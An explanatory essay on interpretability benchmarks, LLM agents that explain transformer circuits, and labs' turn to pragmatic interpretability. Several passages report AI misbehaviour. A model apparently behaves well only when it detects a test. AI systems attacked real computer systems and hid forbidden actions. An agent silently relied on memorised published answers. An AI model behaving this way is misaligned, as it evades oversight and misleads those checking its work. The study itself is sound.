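The compiled transformer does this in two steps. An MLP in the first layer writes 1 wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0, 1, 0. A head in the second layer attends equally to all positions up to the current one, so it outputs the average of their numbers, which is 0 at the first position, (0 + 1)/2 at the second and (0 + 1 + 0)/3 at the third.

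Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, so features never overlap, and the weights are very different from those that training produces. A method could pass every test on such a model and still fail on an ordinary trained one. Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench on Tracr, using further training to give a transformer more natural weights and activations while keeping the compiled model's circuit.

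The training swaps component outputs between inputs. Suppose the main input is "c, x, a" and a second input is "x, x, a". If we replace the compiled MLP's output at the first position with its output there on the second input, its values across the three positions change from 0, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 0, and the final output becomes 1, 1, ⅔. Training pushes the new transformer to give the same output after the same swap. It also penalises any effect from swapping components outside the circuit. Without such a penalty, the model could route information around the intended circuit, as Somani's small transformer did after ordinary retraining.

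Researchers can check whether an explanation of these models is right, which they can't do for GPT-2. But each model learns only one small task, such as counting or sorting, so its components each have a role in only that task and its features are unlikely to overlap. The models are therefore good for testing whether a method can find a component's only role, but poor for testing whether it can pick the right role out of several. A harder benchmark would train one transformer on two programs that share a component, then test whether a method can identify which variable the component supplies in each.

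### An agent that explains circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 InterpBench circuits to test language models that write and run their own experiments. The circuits have one to ten components each, 163 in total. The researchers traced every component back to the program and gave it a short description and one of five tags. For example, the MLP that detects "x" is an "indicator", and the head that averages is an "aggregator".

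The agent, HyVE, receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It takes one component at a time, writes code to inspect the component's activations or attention, and then proposes a role for it. It designs an intervention to test the proposal and decides whether the result supports it. If not, it tries again, up to three times. It sees the five tags only after it has been through the whole circuit, and then chooses one for each component.

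Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of these, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower score counted. A description score of 1 in the table would mean that every description was right.

| Model running the agent | Right tag | Description score | Right task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
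| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tags are a lenient measure. An agent that always answered "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. Qwen chose the right tag two-thirds of the time, but its descriptions were mostly wrong. The description scores are a better measure of whether an agent understood a component, and the best score is 0.59.

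The tests had more problems than the initial proposals. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater found that nearly all the proposals from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed. Raters also scored the test plans out of 2 for whether they would really test the proposal. GPT-5.4's plans scored 1.71 and Claude's scored 1.24, but almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, while Claude's nearly always ran. The plan scores are rough because the raters often disagreed about them.

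One agent's plan for testing the averaging head was weak. The agent proposed that this head collects the signals for "x" from earlier positions and computes the running fraction. To test this, it planned to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the effect varied with the fraction. That would show that the head matters for the fraction, but not whether it attends evenly to all earlier positions or mainly to the ones with an "x". One of the agents' descriptions got this wrong. Looking at the attention pattern on a few inputs would have shown which positions the head attends to.

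An agent can also identify the task correctly without testing anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model and information but no prescribed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations or attention, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. So a correct description of the task is weak evidence that the agent has found out how the model does it.

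HyVE's testing step helped somewhat. Without it, Gemini got 69% of tasks right instead of 83%, and Claude got 65% instead of 75%. GPT-5.4 dropped by only 3 percentage points and Qwen by 1.

### Addition in an ordinary model

Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on Llama-3-8B, using a published circuit for sums of three numbers, such as "A+B+C=". They chose ten components and used their own interventions to determine reference roles for them. They deliberately included four redundant components to test whether the agent would identify them as redundant. Three people then rated the agent's descriptions.

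| Model running the agent | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the worst descriptions here, although it had written the best ones on the benchmark. It often relied on the logit lens, which converts an activation inside the model directly into scores for output tokens. Under the logit lens, the outputs of several components looked like the right answer, but removing those components had little effect, so the logit lens alone doesn't show that a component produces the answer. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that success on small compiled programs may not carry over to ordinary models.

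Because the head L16H1 attends strongly to the third number, Claude first proposed that it is the main route by which that number reaches the end of the prompt. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, which refuted the proposal. Claude then proposed that L16H1 is a backup, and removed it together with two other heads that carry the third number. Accuracy fell well below what it was with only the other two removed. An agent that tested heads only one at a time would have dismissed L16H1 as irrelevant.

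### Marking agents against published circuits

Compiled models are small, so another option is to compare an agent's explanations with those that researchers have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six circuits, which range from 8 heads for completing acronyms to 64 heads for tracking which object is in which box. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and could use activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens. In each round it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments.

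The agent made 6,382 tool calls over three runs of each task, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. A second model then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single step.

Haklay and colleagues doubt that this comparison measures what it should, partly because the published answers may themselves be wrong or incomplete. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit had the label "previous token", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support it. When the researchers checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label still has some basis, since 42% is probably far above chance when a passage has many earlier tokens. It may describe only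 one of the head's functions, or something the head does only in some contexts. An agent that reported this would score lower because its answer disagreed with the paper.

Tests against known circuits can also mislead if the AI doing the analysis remembers the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it correctly listed the three Name Mover Heads and all four S-Inhibition Heads. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms, so a reader of its reports would not have suspected that it knew the circuit. Khan and colleagues left the two IOI models out of their benchmark for this reason.

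To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

If the agent ignored its experiments, raising α should not affect its accuracy. Accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the results. It is hard to tell whether accuracy held up until then because the agent fell back on memory or because it could still detect the real pattern through the noise.

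Even an agent with no memory of a paper can often guess its result. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude proposed an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments. Researchers have studied only a few behaviours in this way, and most involve finding a word and copying it.

### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's behaviour. The researchers swap the matrices that determine where each head attends and, separately, those that determine what it copies. After each swap, they measure how much the model's predictions change on 40 prompts. The distance between the two heads is the average of the two measurements.

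Silhouette scores then test whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. If a head's average distance is 0.1 to the other heads in its group and 0.2 to those in the nearest other group, its score is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score around zero means the head fits another group about equally well.

| Circuit | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Random groups |
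|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones every time, so the measure detects some real structure. Their scores are still not far above zero, and the groups in the colour circuit are barely distinguishable from each other. In four of the five circuits, the agent's higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published ones, but in Pythia's IOI circuit, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

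The swap test can miss a difference in which feature two heads act on. Suppose two heads in the same layer both attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", but one copies only the name and the other only the position. Exchanging their attention matrices changes nothing, because the heads attend to the same place. Exchanging their copying matrices changes nothing either, because the model adds the two outputs and the sum is the same whichever head supplies which part. The test would therefore give these heads a distance of zero, as if they had the same function. Overwriting one head's copying matrices with the other's, without the reverse exchange, would reveal the difference, because either the name or the position signal would disappear.

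A small distance can also mean that neither head matters much on the prompts tested, so a researcher should check that removing the heads has an effect before interpreting it. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a first step and say that it doesn't address all the problems they found.

### The work for 26 heads

These figures allow a rough estimate for the full IOI circuit. Haklay and colleagues used a version with 18 heads. At their average rate, all 26 heads would take about 369 tool calls and 117 rounds, or roughly 1,100 calls for three runs. On Khan and colleagues' benchmark, the three commercial models cost between $0.21 and $0.91 per component, or about $5 to $24 for 26 heads. The real cost would depend on prompt length and how many experiments each head needs, but it would be small compared with a researcher's salary. People have needed about two hours for one attribution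 graph and a day for one circuit in a sparse model.

The swap test also takes little compute. Twenty-six heads form 325 pairs, and each pair needs two exchanges, so 40 prompts would require 26,000 runs of a small model.

If their effects add, two contrasts per head, or 52 in total, are enough to separate three candidate features in each of 26 heads. The agent made fourteen calls per head, but a call that displays an attention pattern doesn't separate any candidates, and neither does a patch between two prompts that differ in several ways. The agents also study each head separately, so they will usually miss interactions unless they have a reason to suspect one, as Claude did with L16H1. Testing every combination of features in every pair of heads would take 2,925 tests, about eight times the number of calls the agent made.

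Choosing a contrast still takes judgment, as one of the agent's own prompts for IOI shows. To find out whether "position or identity matters more", the agent wrote a sentence beginning "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave". Both names now occur twice, so the head has two repeated names and two positions to pass on, and it isn't clear who should receive the gift. Wang and colleagues swapped the first two names, which changes much less and gives a clear prediction for each account.

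Automation has made it easy to write code, run patches and try a label on hundreds of new sentences. Someone still has to decide whether the list of candidate features is complete, whether a new prompt changes only one of them, and whether a pattern that holds 42% of the time deserves a label. The best model on the benchmark got 21% of tags wrong. At that rate, five or six of the 26 heads would have the wrong tag, and a reader would have to check the experiments to find out which. Both studies used models that have since been replaced by stronger ones, so coding errors are probably less common now. Stronger models may also have memorized more published circuits, which would make their explanations harder to grade.

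### Whether full explanation is worth the cost

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

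Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues now consider judging progress this way a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more by testing the prediction that probes built from a few learned features would work better than other probes on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false.

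The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that simple steering can do better than more complex methods. Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

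That experiment did not require finding a circuit, but interpreting its result still depends on knowing what the direction represents. If the direction also represented something like caution, subtracting it could cause bad behaviour that the model would not have shown even when it believed the situation was real. The usual controls for steering experiments are therefore just as important in practical work.

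A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey attributes the change more to urgency than to any failure of circuit research. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

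Neither team calls detailed work pointless. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time, and they don't want work on them to stop. Anthropic published the study of interference weights by Turner and colleagues in August 2026, less than four months before Lindsey's update.

Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will miss important discoveries. One reader of the DeepMind post replied that such discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another answered that most progress comes from modest steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues more narrowly that if interpretability has to beat less resource-intensive methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever performs best on those tasks, whether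 or not it produces any understanding.

Cammarata's case for continuing depends on how much effort the work will take. If most neurons already have one understandable job, researchers can study the network directly, and Cammarata proposes that agents run the experiments on a large scale. Others are not persuaded. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure measures how much of the work is done, while Cammarata is arguing about how hard the rest will be, so the figure doesn't refute the argument. The agent studies give some support to the idea that experiments will take little effort, but rather less to the idea that agents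 can already be trusted to choose and interpret them.

The practical work will also have to determine which feature a component acts on. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a real company's system during a security test, and investigators find a direction that was active at the time. The direction might represent "this is only a test" or "this is a hacking task", and the two nearly always occur together in security tests. To separate them, the investigators would need hacking tasks that are plainly real and tests that don't involve hacking.
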